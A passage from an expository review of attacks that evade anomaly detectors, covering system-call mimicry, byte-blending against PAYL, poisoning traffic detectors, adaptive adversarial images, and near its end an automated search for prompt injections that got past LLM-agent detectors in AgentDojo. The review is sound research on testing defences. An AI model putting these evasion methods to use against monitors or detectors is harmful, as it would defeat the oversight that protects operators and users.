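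1. It starts from the last five calls that the server makes before the attacker takes control.
2. It considers every call that would complete a familiar run of six. Any other call would cause a mismatch, so the search ignores it.
3. If one of the permitted calls is the next step of the attack, the search can count that step as done. It can also use nearly any permitted call as harmless padding.
4. It repeats this from each new position, remembering the last five calls and the number of steps done, until it has completed the attack or has nowhere new to go.

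The search had only tens of thousands of positions to check, so it took less than a second, but it found nothing. Three of the calls in the original attack could not be reached through familiar runs, so every version that kept them would have caused mismatches. pH would therefore have worked against an attacker who insisted on that exact attack.

But the attacker didn't need those three calls. One created a new directory, and an existing one would do. The other two gave the attacker a live command session on the machine. Wagner and Soto replaced the session with a single fixed action, adding a hidden administrator account that the attacker could use later. The search then found a sequence of about 135 calls, of which eight carried out the attack and the rest were padding.

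This sequence had no mismatches, so the attack did not depend on pH's tolerance of a few mismatches before it reacts strongly. A stricter threshold would not have helped, because zero is the lowest possible score and harmless activity also scores zero.

Finding the sequence took a few hours once the software was ready. Wagner and Soto checked it with stide, a related detector that is stricter than pH because it stores whole runs, using the baseline they had already collected. They did not turn the sequence into a working attack or try it on a protected machine, so the experiment shows that the detector would have accepted these calls, but not that an intruder could have carried them out. The experiment also covers only one attack, one server program and one detector. Wagner and Soto considered this enough to show that the risk exists, but not how large it is.

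Wagner and Soto also gave the attacker the target's baseline. This is more realistic if baselines differ little between machines. Hofmeyr and colleagues conjectured that differences in configuration and use would give most systems their own baseline, so a method of breaking into one would not automatically work on another. Wagner and Soto expected machines with the same software to have very similar baselines, but they did not measure the differences. An attacker who guessed the baseline wrong would face pH's delays.

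On the other hand, the training favoured the detector in one respect. The server had done little except send large files, so its baseline was narrow. A server that also handled uploads, failed logins and interrupted connections would have more familiar runs, and the search would have more possible paths.

### Checking what each call does

The disguised attack depended on pH ignoring both the calls' arguments, which would have distinguished the password file from an ordinary one, and whether the padding calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto recommended recording arguments and error codes, and keeping the baseline as small and precise as possible.

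Either record would probably have exposed their sequence. A file server has little reason to add a line to the password file, and dozens of failing calls in a row would be unusual. The attacker would then have to find padding calls that succeed and a useful file that the server normally changes, which is harder but may still be possible.

The drawback is that the baseline takes longer to learn. If customers upload files with names they choose, a detector that stores exact file names will raise an alarm at every upload, so its designer has to group the names, perhaps by directory. The attacker can then pick any file in the same directory.

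Other researchers tried recording the program's state. A running program keeps a call stack, a list of the functions that have not yet finished and where to return after each one. An intruder's code may make a system call with the right name but from the wrong place in the program. In *Polymorphic Blending Attacks*, their 2006 study of network detectors, Fogla, Sharif and colleagues describe recording this state as an answer to mimicry, but add that a more sophisticated attack, published in 2005, could evade most detectors based on system calls.

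Some attacks cause damage without any unusual system call that either kind of detector could examine. Wagner and Soto give the example of a mail program that an intruder has altered to change "is" to "isn't" in every third message from the chief executive. The program makes the same calls to open, write and send as before. They thought an attacker could do only limited harm to the rest of the machine this way, but the altered messages could still mislead their recipients.

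### Traffic with the right mix of bytes

Fogla and colleagues studied a detector that monitors network traffic instead of programs. By then, attackers often encrypted the harmful part of each copy of an attack with a different key, so signature detectors had no fixed string to match. But encrypted data look random, while web traffic consists mostly of letters, digits and punctuation, so an anomaly detector can detect the difference.

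The detector, PAYL, counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet, a small block of data sent over the network. It keeps a separate baseline for each packet length. If $f_i$ is the usual share of byte value $i$, $\sigma_i$ its standard deviation and $g_i$ its share in the new packet, the score is

$$s = \sum_{i} \frac{\lvert g_i - f_i \rvert}{\sigma_i + \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A second version counts pairs of neighbouring bytes, which captures a little of their order.

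To get past PAYL, the attacker replaces each byte value in the attack with one that is common in normal traffic, much as in a newspaper cryptogram, and includes a table for reversing the substitution. The attacker then adds padding until the proportions are right. The difficulty is that padding can only add bytes. If some value is already too common, the packet has to grow until that value's share falls to the normal level. Fogla and colleagues prove that the shortest packet with exactly the normal proportions has length

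$$L' = L \times \max_i \frac{h_i}{f_i}$$

where $L$ is the length before padding and $h_i$ is the share of byte value $i$ at that stage.

Suppose normal traffic is 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and a 100-byte attack uses three symbols 40, 30 and 30 times. If the attacker replaces the most common symbol with a and the other two with b and c, then c makes up 30% of the attack instead of 20%. To match normal traffic, the attacker must pad the packet to 150 bytes by adding 35 a's and 15 b's. Replacing the most common symbol with c would have required 200 bytes. Matching common symbols with common symbols is a good rule, and it is essentially what Fogla and colleagues did.

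Pairs are harder because choosing a substitution that produces only normal pairs is an NP-complete problem, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. Fogla and colleagues used a quick approximation that leaves a few abnormal pairs but was good enough.

The researchers trained PAYL on 14 days of web traffic to their university department, more than four million packets. The simulated attacker knew how the detector worked and could watch ordinary traffic to the target, but did not know the exact threshold. For packets of a given length, the attacker's estimate of the baseline stabilized after 8 to 14 packets when it was based on single bytes, and after 18 to 40 when it was based on byte pairs.

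For comparison, they first tried CLET, an existing tool that also pads attacks to resemble normal traffic but makes no substitutions. PAYL detected every copy. For packets of 1,460 bytes, the version that counts single bytes scored all of CLET's attacks at 355 or higher, while a threshold of 82 would flag only 1% of normal packets.

The new attack could get past PAYL at every false-positive rate tested, as long as the attacker split it across enough packets. Splitting it leaves more room for padding in each packet. The attack counts as undetected only if every packet scores below the threshold. The table gives the smallest number of packets needed for each of two substitution methods.

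| Share of normal packets flagged | 418 bytes, single / pairs | 730 bytes, single / pairs | 1,460 bytes, single / pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 / 12 | 5 / 5 | 3 / 2 |
| 1% | 12 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| 0.1% | 5 / 6 | 2 / 3 | 1 / 1 |
| 0.01% | 5 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 |

An operator who flagged one in ten normal packets would get more false alarms than they could handle and would still miss an attack spread over five packets of 730 bytes. Lowering the threshold makes the attacker send a few more packets, which takes almost no extra effort.

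Counting byte pairs helped very little, even though it uses more information. The disguised attacks got higher scores, but so did normal packets, because pairs vary more than single bytes. At 1,460 bytes, keeping the false-positive rate at 1% required raising the threshold from 82 to 531. Adding detail to a baseline helps only if it increases the gap between attacks and harmless data by more than it increases the variation within the harmless data.

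The experiment used one real attack and traffic from one network, and the attacker needed control of a machine that already communicated with the target. A packet can have the right proportions of letters and still contain a program, which is unusual in a request for a web page. Fogla and colleagues acknowledge that detectors that look for executable code might catch the disguised attack, but these need more computation for each packet, which matters on a fast network.

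### Features chosen in secret

Fogla and colleagues suggest limiting what the attacker knows about the detector. The detector could count pairs of bytes separated by a gap that it chooses at random before training, instead of pairs of neighbouring bytes. With a gap of one byte, the word "GET" followed by a space gives the pairs G–T and E–space. An attacker who matches the neighbouring pairs may get these wrong. The detector can also combine several gaps, so the attacker has to match all of them at once.

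A secret gap is more like a cryptographic key than a baseline is, because ordinary traffic does not reveal which gap the operator picked. But the key is very short. If the gap can take ten values and the detector uses three of them, there are 120 possible combinations, compared with at least $2^{128}$ for a modern encryption key. The operator can't just allow much larger gaps, since Fogla and colleagues expected the method to work when the gap is small compared with the packet. Distant bytes are only weakly related, so pairs of them would be of little use for recognizing normal traffic.

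The gap also stays the same after training. An attacker who can see which packets get through could try one combination after another, so the operator would do better to record alarms quietly than to block packets at once. Some attackers might not need to guess if they can disguise an attack so that it has normal pairs at all ten gaps, although this would probably take much more padding.

In preliminary tests, small gaps captured enough of the structure of normal traffic to make an accurate detector. Fogla and colleagues left a thorough analysis for later and reported no test against an attacker who tries to work out the gaps. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of gaps.

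### Changing what the detector learns

So far the attacker has had to work with a fixed baseline. But network traffic changes over the months, so operators retrain their detectors. An attacker can influence the retraining just by sending traffic, which is called poisoning.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *ANTIDOTE*, tested poisoning on a detector for Abilene, a backbone network that connected American universities. The detector looks for sudden floods of traffic, such as a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a victim more data than it can handle. Every five minutes it takes a list $y$ of the traffic volumes on all the links. Links tend to get busy together, so most of the variation lies along a few directions, which a technique called principal component analysis (PCA) finds. The detector treats movement along these directions as normal and measures what remains.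 It raises an alarm if

$$\lVert (I - VV^{\top})(y - \mu) \rVert^2 > Q$$

where $\mu$ is the average traffic, the columns of $V$ are the normal directions, $I$ is the identity matrix and $Q$ is the threshold. On Abilene, four directions captured most of the variation.

Suppose there are only two links and one normal direction. Traffic on the first link varies a lot and traffic on the second hardly changes, so the normal direction points along the first link. A flood of 10 units on the second link is at a distance of 10 from that direction. If the detector raises an alarm above a distance of 8, it catches the flood.

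An attacker who plans the flood in advance could send extra traffic over the second link whenever the first is busy during the training week. If the second link then varies by 4 units for every 3 on the first, the normal direction becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. The same flood now has a component of 8 along the normal direction and lies only 6 away from it, so it raises no alarm at the same threshold.

The extra traffic, which Rubinstein and colleagues call chaff, does no damage in itself. In their experiment, the attacker sent it for a week along the route of the planned flood. The researchers then simulated floods on all 144 routes through the network, one at a time, in every five-minute slot of the following week.

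Without poisoning, the detector missed 3.67% of the floods. It missed 28% when an attacker who could see only the traffic entering the network at one point raised average traffic on the affected links by 10%. If attempts succeeded independently, this attacker would need about four on average instead of 27. An attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, raised the share of missed floods to 38% with the same amount of extra traffic, and to over 90% with 30% extra. Nobody could have that knowledge, but Rubinstein and colleagues included this case to find the limits of the method. They thought someone would probably notice 30% extra traffic.

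An attacker can attract less attention by adding a little more chaff each week. Rubinstein and colleagues call this the Boiling Frog attack, after the folk tale about a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. When the chaff increased average traffic by 5% a week, the detector missed half the floods after three weeks. At 15% a week, it missed more than 70%.

The detector had some protection against this because, before each retraining, it removed everything it had flagged. But it judged each week's traffic by the previous week's baseline, so with growth of 5% or less it rejected only about 5% of the chaff. Under the fastest schedule, it rejected more at first, until the accepted chaff had distorted the baseline enough for the rest to pass.

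These multi-week results come from artificial traffic with the same pattern every week. The real data changed so much that the detector was unreliable from one week to the next, even without poisoning. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that stable traffic should be the easy case for the detector, so a failure there is strong evidence against it. The exact rates may still differ on a real network. On a changing network, gradual poisoning can also look just like legitimate growth in traffic.

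### Training that resists unusual data

Rubinstein and colleagues' defence, also called ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector learns. PCA finds the directions with the greatest variance, and variance depends on squared distances, so a few extreme measurements can have a large effect. ANTIDOTE instead measures spread by the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the median is 3 and the median distance from it, called the median absolute deviation, is 1. If an attacker changes the 5 to 500, the standard deviation jumps from about 1.6 to 222, but the median absolute deviation is still 1. ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which this more stable measure is largest. It also sets the threshold from medians, using a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, because real traffic had more large departures than a bell curve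 would predict.

Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE was almost as accurate as the original detector on clean data and far better on poisoned data. It rejected more of the chaff and protected nearly all the routes. It is a more convincing defense than the secret gaps because the researchers tested it against the attacks it was meant to stop.

The median resists tampering only if the attacker alters a minority of the data. If three of the five numbers become 300, 400 and 500, the median is 300. An attacker who raised traffic slightly in most five-minute slots could therefore also move the median, although this would take more chaff than adding it only at busy times.

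Poisoning also matters for malware detection, where the malware keeps changing. Some systems have a second detector that watches for drift, which occurs when new files no longer resemble the ones the malware classifier was trained on. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out that drift detectors differ from classifiers in purpose and design, so it was unclear how evasion and poisoning would work against the two together. Their study examines drift detectors alone and in combination with classifiers. An attacker facing both may have to produce a file that the classifier labels harmless and the drift detector does not flag as unfamiliar.

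### Imitating a customer's spending

A bank can keep a baseline for each customer, and a thief can try either strategy against it. The economics are different because every disguised purchase is part of the theft. A calculation with invented figures illustrates how much this limits the thief, but it doesn't measure how well any real bank's detector works.

Suppose a customer makes five purchases a week, averaging $40 with a standard deviation of $15. The bank flags any purchase above $85, which is three standard deviations above the average, and any week with more than eight purchases. A thief who has only the card number tries to spend $900 and fails. A thief who has read the customer's statements can make three purchases of $85 a week. The bank flags none of them, but the thief gets only $255 a week, and only until the customer looks at the next statement.

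The thief might hope to raise the limit by poisoning. Say the bank keeps updating the average with every purchase it accepts and always sets the limit $45 above it. If a share $s$ of the purchases are the thief's, all made at the limit, the average $c$ settles where

$$c = (1-s)\times 40 + s\,(c + 45), \quad\text{so}\quad c = 40 + \frac{45s}{1-s}$$

If the thief makes three of every eight purchases, $s$ is 0.375 and the average settles at $67. The limit rises only to $112 because the real customer's purchases keep pulling the average down. The thief now gets $336 a week, which is more than $255 but far less than spending $900 at once.

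A robust baseline reduces even this gain. If the bank uses the median instead of the average, and the customer's spending follows a bell curve, the thief can raise the baseline only from $40 to about $53, and the limit to about $98. Secret or hard-to-see features would help too. A thief who has studied the customer's statement knows the amounts and shops, but still has to guess which phone the customer uses and how quickly they type a password.

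But when the account belongs to the fraudster, $s$ is 1, so no honest purchases pull the average down and the limit can keep rising. The fraudster can spend a little more each month, pay every bill, and then make a very large purchase without paying for it. Bankers call this bust-out fraud. The median gives no protection here because all the data come from the fraudster. The bank needs a limit that doesn't depend on the account's own history.

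## Experiments with images altered to escape detection

In the network experiments, researchers had to invent a separate disguise for each detector, such as padding packets or adding system calls. Image classifiers allow a more general method. An attacker can slightly change any of the thousands of numbers that make up an image, and a computer can calculate how each change would affect the classifier's answer. If it can also calculate the effect on the detector's score, the attacker can search for changes that fool both.

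An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it, usually through changes too small for a person to notice. Someone might use one to get a banned picture past a website's filter. By 2017, many attempts to make classifiers resist such changes had failed, so researchers tried to detect and reject the altered images instead. They hoped that altered images would differ statistically from natural ones even when they looked the same.

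### Fooling the classifier and the detector together

Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Six did much worse than people had believed, even against an attacker who didn't know the detector was there. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector could beat all ten, though sometimes only by changing the image more.

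Their attack starts with the classifier alone. The classifier computes a score $Z_i$ for each label $i$ and picks the label with the highest score. To turn an image $x$ into an image $x'$ that the classifier labels $t$, the attacker minimises

$$\lVert x'-x\rVert^2 + c\cdot\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second measures how far $t$'s score is below the leading label's. If "truck" scores 9 and "horse" scores 4, the second term starts at 5 for an attacker who wants "horse" and falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. $\kappa$ is the lead the attacker wants, and $c$ balances the two terms. The computer works out how each pixel affects the total, adjusts all the pixels slightly to reduce it, and repeats.

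An attacker who knows about the detector adds to the attack's objective another term that is positive whenever the detector would flag the image. The same procedure then searches for an image that fools both the classifier and the detector.

### Three statistical detectors

One of the detectors, kernel density estimation, compares an image with training images that have the label the classifier has just given it. If $X_t$ is the set of those training images and $h(x)$ is the output of the classifier's last hidden layer, the score is

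$$\mathrm{KDE}(x) = \frac{1}{\lvert X_t\rvert}\sum_{s\in X_t}\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x)-h(s)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

A training image adds almost 1 to the sum if it is very close to $x$ and almost nothing if it is far away, with $\sigma$ setting the distance scale. The detector flags images with a low score.

This detector failed on CIFAR-10 even before the attacker adapted to it. In 80% of cases, the altered image had a higher density than the original, so lowering the threshold would tend to flag the originals first. Glow had a similar problem with images of house numbers, but it worked from raw pixels, whereas this detector used features from a network trained to recognise objects.

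On MNIST the detector did catch the ordinary attack, so Carlini and Wagner added the term

$$\max\big(-\ln \mathrm{KDE}(x') - m,\; 0\big)$$

where $m$ is the median of $-\ln\mathrm{KDE}$ over the training images. The term disappears once the altered image looks more typical than half the training images, which means that the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold. They first found an image that fooled the classifier, then continued from there with the new term included.

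The attack succeeded, but the average distortion (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes) rose from 2.05 to 3.81. If the changes were spread evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel's change would rise from about 7% to about 14% of the range from black to white, at which point people begin to notice that something is wrong. So the detector made the attack harder on this dataset. Keeping its baseline secret would not have helped much, because an attacker with a separate 5% of the training images did just as well.

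A second detector used principal component analysis, as the traffic detector for Abilene did. Altered digits differed from natural ones mainly in directions along which natural digits hardly vary. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the image margins. The creators of MNIST had centred smaller images on a 28-by-28 grid, so pixels near the border are nearly always exactly 0, but an ordinary attack changes them slightly.

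The detector had therefore picked up a quirk of MNIST. It found no difference between altered and natural images in CIFAR-10, where photographs fill the whole frame. Even on MNIST, an attacker can leave the margins unchanged. Carlini and Wagner evaded the detector by restricting their changes to the directions in which natural digits vary.

The third detector tests sets of images. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that a two-sample test could recognise sets containing altered images using only 10 to 100 examples. The test measures how much a suspect set differs from a natural one, then repeatedly shuffles images between the sets and measures the difference again. If the original difference is larger than nearly all those measured after shuffling, the sets probably come from different distributions.

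The test failed against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack with 100 MNIST images, and even with all 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. In theory, larger batches should make any difference easier to detect with the best possible test. But a particular test benefits from more images only if it measures something that the attack changes, and researchers have to use an approximation of this one because the exact version takes too long to compute.

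### Second networks and random networks

Trained detectors did no better. Two of them caught at least 98% of unadapted attacks on MNIST, but Carlini and Wagner, with full knowledge of the detectors, evaded both every time with only 10–13% more distortion. On CIFAR-10, the same detectors flagged 40% of natural images when set to catch 70% of unadapted attacks. A third detector, which used the outputs of the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of attacks made by simple methods. It caught 81% of those made by the stronger attack while flagging 28% of natural images, and an adapted attack defeated it completely.

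The detector that was hardest to evade used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network. This detector runs each image through 30 random versions of the classifier and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of attacks that weren't adapted to evade it, and 60% after Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to adapt their attack.

Carlini and Wagner found that the detector's term varied on a very different scale from the rest of the objective, so no value of the weight $c$ could balance them. They replaced the term with a requirement that many fixed versions of the network all give the same wrong label. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the distortion was about five times as large as before, but people still couldn't see it. If they had stopped after their first attempt, they would have wrongly reported that the detector withstands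 adaptive attacks.

A test from 2019 failed in much the same way. It adds random noise to an image and measures how the classifier's scores change. An ordinary adversarial example lies in a small region surrounded by images that the classifier labels correctly, so noise tends to push the scores back towards the true label. The test's designers reported catching 99% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and they had also tried an attack that accounted for the noise.

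Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, tried a mimicry attack instead. They recorded the average scores of harmless images with each label, with and without noise, and altered images until their scores matched these averages. At a 5% false-positive rate, the test then caught at most 2.2% of the altered images, less than the 5% that random flagging would catch. A new detector trained on these images caught 62.7%, but the rate fell to 1.7% when they attacked it directly. Repeated rounds of attack and retraining raised the rate only to 2.9%.

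### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved a general result that makes designing a better detector look like a less promising response to each of these failures. Suppose that a detector labels a natural image correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every version of the image within a distance $\varepsilon$. Then one can use it to build a classifier that correctly labels every version within $\varepsilon/2$, without rejecting any. However, this classifier would be extremely slow.

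Error-correcting codes work on the same principle, in that a code that can detect four errors can also correct two. Suppose a sender transmits 0 as 00000 and 1 as 11111. If noise flips up to four bits, the receiver can tell that something went wrong, because turning one valid message into the other takes five flips. If noise flips at most two bits, the receiver can also repair the message. For example, 01001 is two flips from 00000 and three from 11111, so the sender must have meant 0.

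In the theorem, images that the detector accepts play the part of valid messages. Given an altered image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on $\hat x$. If the detector accepts the image and gives it a label, the classifier uses that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat x$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label of that image.

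The search always finds something if $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the natural image $x$, because $x$ itself is in range and the detector accepts it. It may find a different image $x'$ first. But $x'$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $\hat x$, and $\hat x$ is at most $\varepsilon/2$ from $x$, so

$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \varepsilon$$

The detector either rejects or correctly labels everything within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. It accepted $x'$, so the label must be right.

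Conversely, a classifier that is always right within $\varepsilon/2$ gives a slow detector that works within $\varepsilon$. This detector rejects an image if any image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it gets a different label. Suppose it accepts an altered image at most $\varepsilon$ from the original. The point halfway between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels that point correctly because it is close to the original. It must give the altered image the same correct label, or the detector would have rejected it. However, the detector also rejects natural images on which the classifier is not robust.

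### Checking whether a claim is plausible

Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims. By 2022, researchers had a fairly good idea of how robust a classifier could be but no comparable standard for detectors. The theorem converts a claim about a detector into one about a classifier at half the distance.

For example, a detector from 2021 came with a classifier that mislabelled 5% of natural CIFAR-10 images. The detector missed at most 19% of attacks within a distance of 4 and flagged at most 20% of natural images. Even if these errors never overlapped, the detector and classifier together would handle at least 56% of images correctly. The theorem then gives a classifier that is right on 56% of images for attacks within a distance of 2, while the best classifier Tramèr knew of was right on 10%.

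Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier better than any then known, most of them by a wide margin. These four results are all for CIFAR-10:

| Detector | Accuracy implied at half the distance | Best known classifier at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance (2018) | at least 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues (2019) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Kernel density (2017) | at least 43% | 36% |
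| Noise test (2019) | at least 66% | 79% |

Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, so Tramèr was treating their results as claims about the worst possible attack, which some of the researchers might not have intended. But the 2021 detector had been tested against an adaptive attack, which was probably too weak. On MNIST, its designers reported good detection of changes larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed that much change could often replace an image of a 3 with a different image, of an 8.

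Hosseini and colleagues had already broken the noise test, yet it passed the check. The check can therefore show that a claim is implausible, but passing it does not show that the claim is true.

The theorem also can't prove that a claim is false, because a slow robust classifier might be easier to build than a fast one. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to four brightness steps either way, the search covers about $10^{2931}$ images, and nobody has tried to build classifiers with that much computing power. Tramèr doubted that the extra computing power would help. Robustly trained classifiers already get every CIFAR-10 training image right, and their errors on new images seem to come from a shortage of data, but the theorem's construction adds no data.

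Results for detectors and classifiers with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. In the examples Tramèr compared, a classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images when no pixel value could change by more than 4/255 of the brightness range. A detector provably handled 37% when that limit was doubled to 8/255.

### What newer detectors have achieved

Attacking the classifier and the detector together has become a common test. *USAD* (2026), which presents a newer statistical detector, and *GraphRectify* (2026), which transfers detectors between networks, both include it. The main tests of *FeatureLens* (2025), however, use three standard attacks on the classifier, which in their usual form ignore the detector.

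Older detectors still fail against images altered to escape detection. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) attacked four of them on CIFAR-10, changing each pixel value by up to 8/255. With the threshold set to flag about 5% of harmless images, a simplified Mahalanobis detector missed every altered image, and two scores based on the classifier's confidence missed more than 99%.

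The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 0.0055, so it ranked the altered images as more normal than nearly all the natural ones. If an operator started flagging images that look suspiciously normal, the attacker could aim for the middle of the range instead, as Carlini and Wagner did with the median.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector did better. It is a second network, trained on images that fool the classifier and are also hard for the detector, and it flags an image when it assigns a low probability to the classifier's label. When they attacked it directly, 57% of the altered images got through, compared with 99.8% for a version without this training. But when the attack limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each value, 96% got through.

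The second network is trained to give altered images their original labels. The detector is therefore partly a robust classifier, as one would expect of a working detector given Tramèr's theorem.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, detect altered images by their margin, which is the gap between the classifier's highest and second-highest scores. The margin is zero at the boundary between two labels. Suppose it can change by at most 2 for each unit of distance, and the attacker can move an image by at most 0.5. An image pushed across a boundary is then at most 0.5 beyond it, so its margin is at most 1. A detector that rejects every image with a margin of 1 or less will catch every successful attack within that limit, whatever the attacker knows.

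Many natural images also have small margins, so the detector can flag them by mistake. With an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier and an allowed distance of 0.5, one version of the detector flagged 93.6% of natural images. Retraining the classifier to resist altered images reduced this to 32.2%, while the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. At a distance of 0.1, a detector for a larger model caught every attack in the test and flagged only 3.6% of natural images.

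For ordinary classifiers, nobody can calculate a useful limit on how fast the margin changes, so the detector estimates that limit for each image. On one such CIFAR-10 classifier, the detector rejected every attack in the test, but the mathematical guarantee covered only 62–82% of them. The detector offers no guarantee against larger changes to the images.

The master's thesis *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) tried a method from factory inspection, where it is used to detect defects such as scratches. Rojas trained ten small networks to imitate a larger one on natural images only. The detector flags an image when the small networks fail to reproduce the larger network's output.

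Rojas then attacked this detector and three others with full knowledge of how they worked, trying 12 balances between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. At a 10% false-positive rate, all the detectors failed on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. On house numbers, the attack succeeded against the new detector about 20% of the time and against the other three almost always. All the detectors withstood the attack on MNIST, but Rojas's attack took only 20 steps and could change each pixel by no more than a tenth of its range. Rojas acknowledges that a longer search might succeed more often.

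Another approach is to monitor submissions for signs of an attacker's search. An attacker who can't see inside a classifier may have to submit many slightly different versions of one image, which a detector can notice by comparing recent submissions. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports that an adaptive attack called OARS got past such a detector only by adding a great deal of noise. The paper argues that any other adaptive attack would need a similar amount, but this is a prediction about attacks nobody has tried. An attacker could also train a copy of the classifier and do most of the searching on it, where the operator can't see.

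### Inputs without a nearby original

Tramèr's theorem assumes that the attacker starts with a natural input and can move only a limited distance from it. The proof also requires a distance measure under which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Tramèr points out that this condition fails for adversarial patches, such as stickers placed on an object, if distance is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels a patch covers.

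Text attacks need not respect such a limit on the size of the change. The person who asked a chatbot to play a retired crossword editor did not start with a harmless prompt and change a few letters. One could measure distance by counting changed words, but the attacker would not have to keep it small.

Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, study attackers who can submit any input, and say Tramèr's theorem does not apply there. They prove instead that, for classification tasks a computer can learn efficiently, either some attack fools every defender with much less computing power than the attacker, or some defence withstands every attacker with much less computing power than the defender. "Much less" means below roughly the square root, so a party that can perform a trillion operations would face opponents limited to fewer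 than about a million.

The proof relies on each input having only one right label. If two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so a defender can use disagreement as a warning. But two good summaries of the same document may differ in every sentence, so comparing them reveals little about whether either is wrong.

An earlier version of this work, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025), compares detecting an attack with answering correctly despite it. For classification, a defender who can do one can also do the other. Gluch and Goldwasser also construct a task with many right answers in which, under some cryptographic assumptions, the defender can answer correctly but provably cannot detect the attack. They built the task for the proof, so we can't infer from it how often this happens when a model writes summaries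 or answers questions.

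## Experiments with attackers who adapt to language-model detectors

Attackers who target language models rely mostly on trial and error. They write an input, or have a language model write one, see how the detector and the target model respond, and try again. They can't change text by tiny amounts and calculate the effect of each change, as they can with an image, because swapping one word can change the meaning of a whole sentence.

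This approach has worked against most of the detectors researchers have tried it on, but many of these were classifiers trained on known attacks. There is less evidence about detectors built without labelled attacks, and some of it comes from those detectors' designers.

### Twelve defences against a patient search

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, and presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Four of the defences are detectors that screen what a model reads. The others add protective instructions to the prompt, retrain the model to resist attacks, or rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know.

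They tested the four detectors in AgentDojo, the simulated office used in the study of prompt injection probes, with 80 pairings of a user's task and an attacker's goal. For each pairing, an automated search worked as follows:

1. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote new versions of the injected text after seeing some earlier versions and how they had done.
2. The software ran each version in the simulator and recorded what the agent did, whether the detector raised an alarm, and how confident the detector was.
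3. Another language model rated each attempt from 1 to 10 for how close it had come to the attacker's goal.
4. The software kept a varied set of the best attempts and returned some of them to the first model.

The ratings matter because feedback of only "success" or "failure" gives a search no guidance until an attempt succeeds. The search stopped after 800 unsuccessful attempts.

The table compares this search with AgentDojo's fixed attack, which uses the same template every time. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed with the detector running.

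| Detector | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search succeeds (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Search succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) | Tasks completed (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

When Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent, the search succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the detectors and 71% of the time against PIGuard. It didn't need many tries. The median successful search took between 21 and 46, depending on the detector, compared with 13 when there was no detector. (The figures for Protect AI leave out some tasks that its false alarms made impossible, which may be why one of them is higher than the figure for no detector.)

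PIGuard scored perfectly against the fixed attack. It also resisted the search best, but the agent completed about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard running. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the detectors would still resist the search if operators tuned them to an acceptable false-positive rate.

More than 500 people also attacked some of the same defences in a contest with $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which defence was running, if any. In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours the people, because up to several hundred of them tried each scenario and the search ran only once on each. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%. The search also used a language model from 2025, and a newer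 one would probably do better.

An earlier, smaller study reached a similar conclusion. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) bypassed all eight agent defences they tested, with success rates consistently above 50%.

### Attacks that read like office instructions

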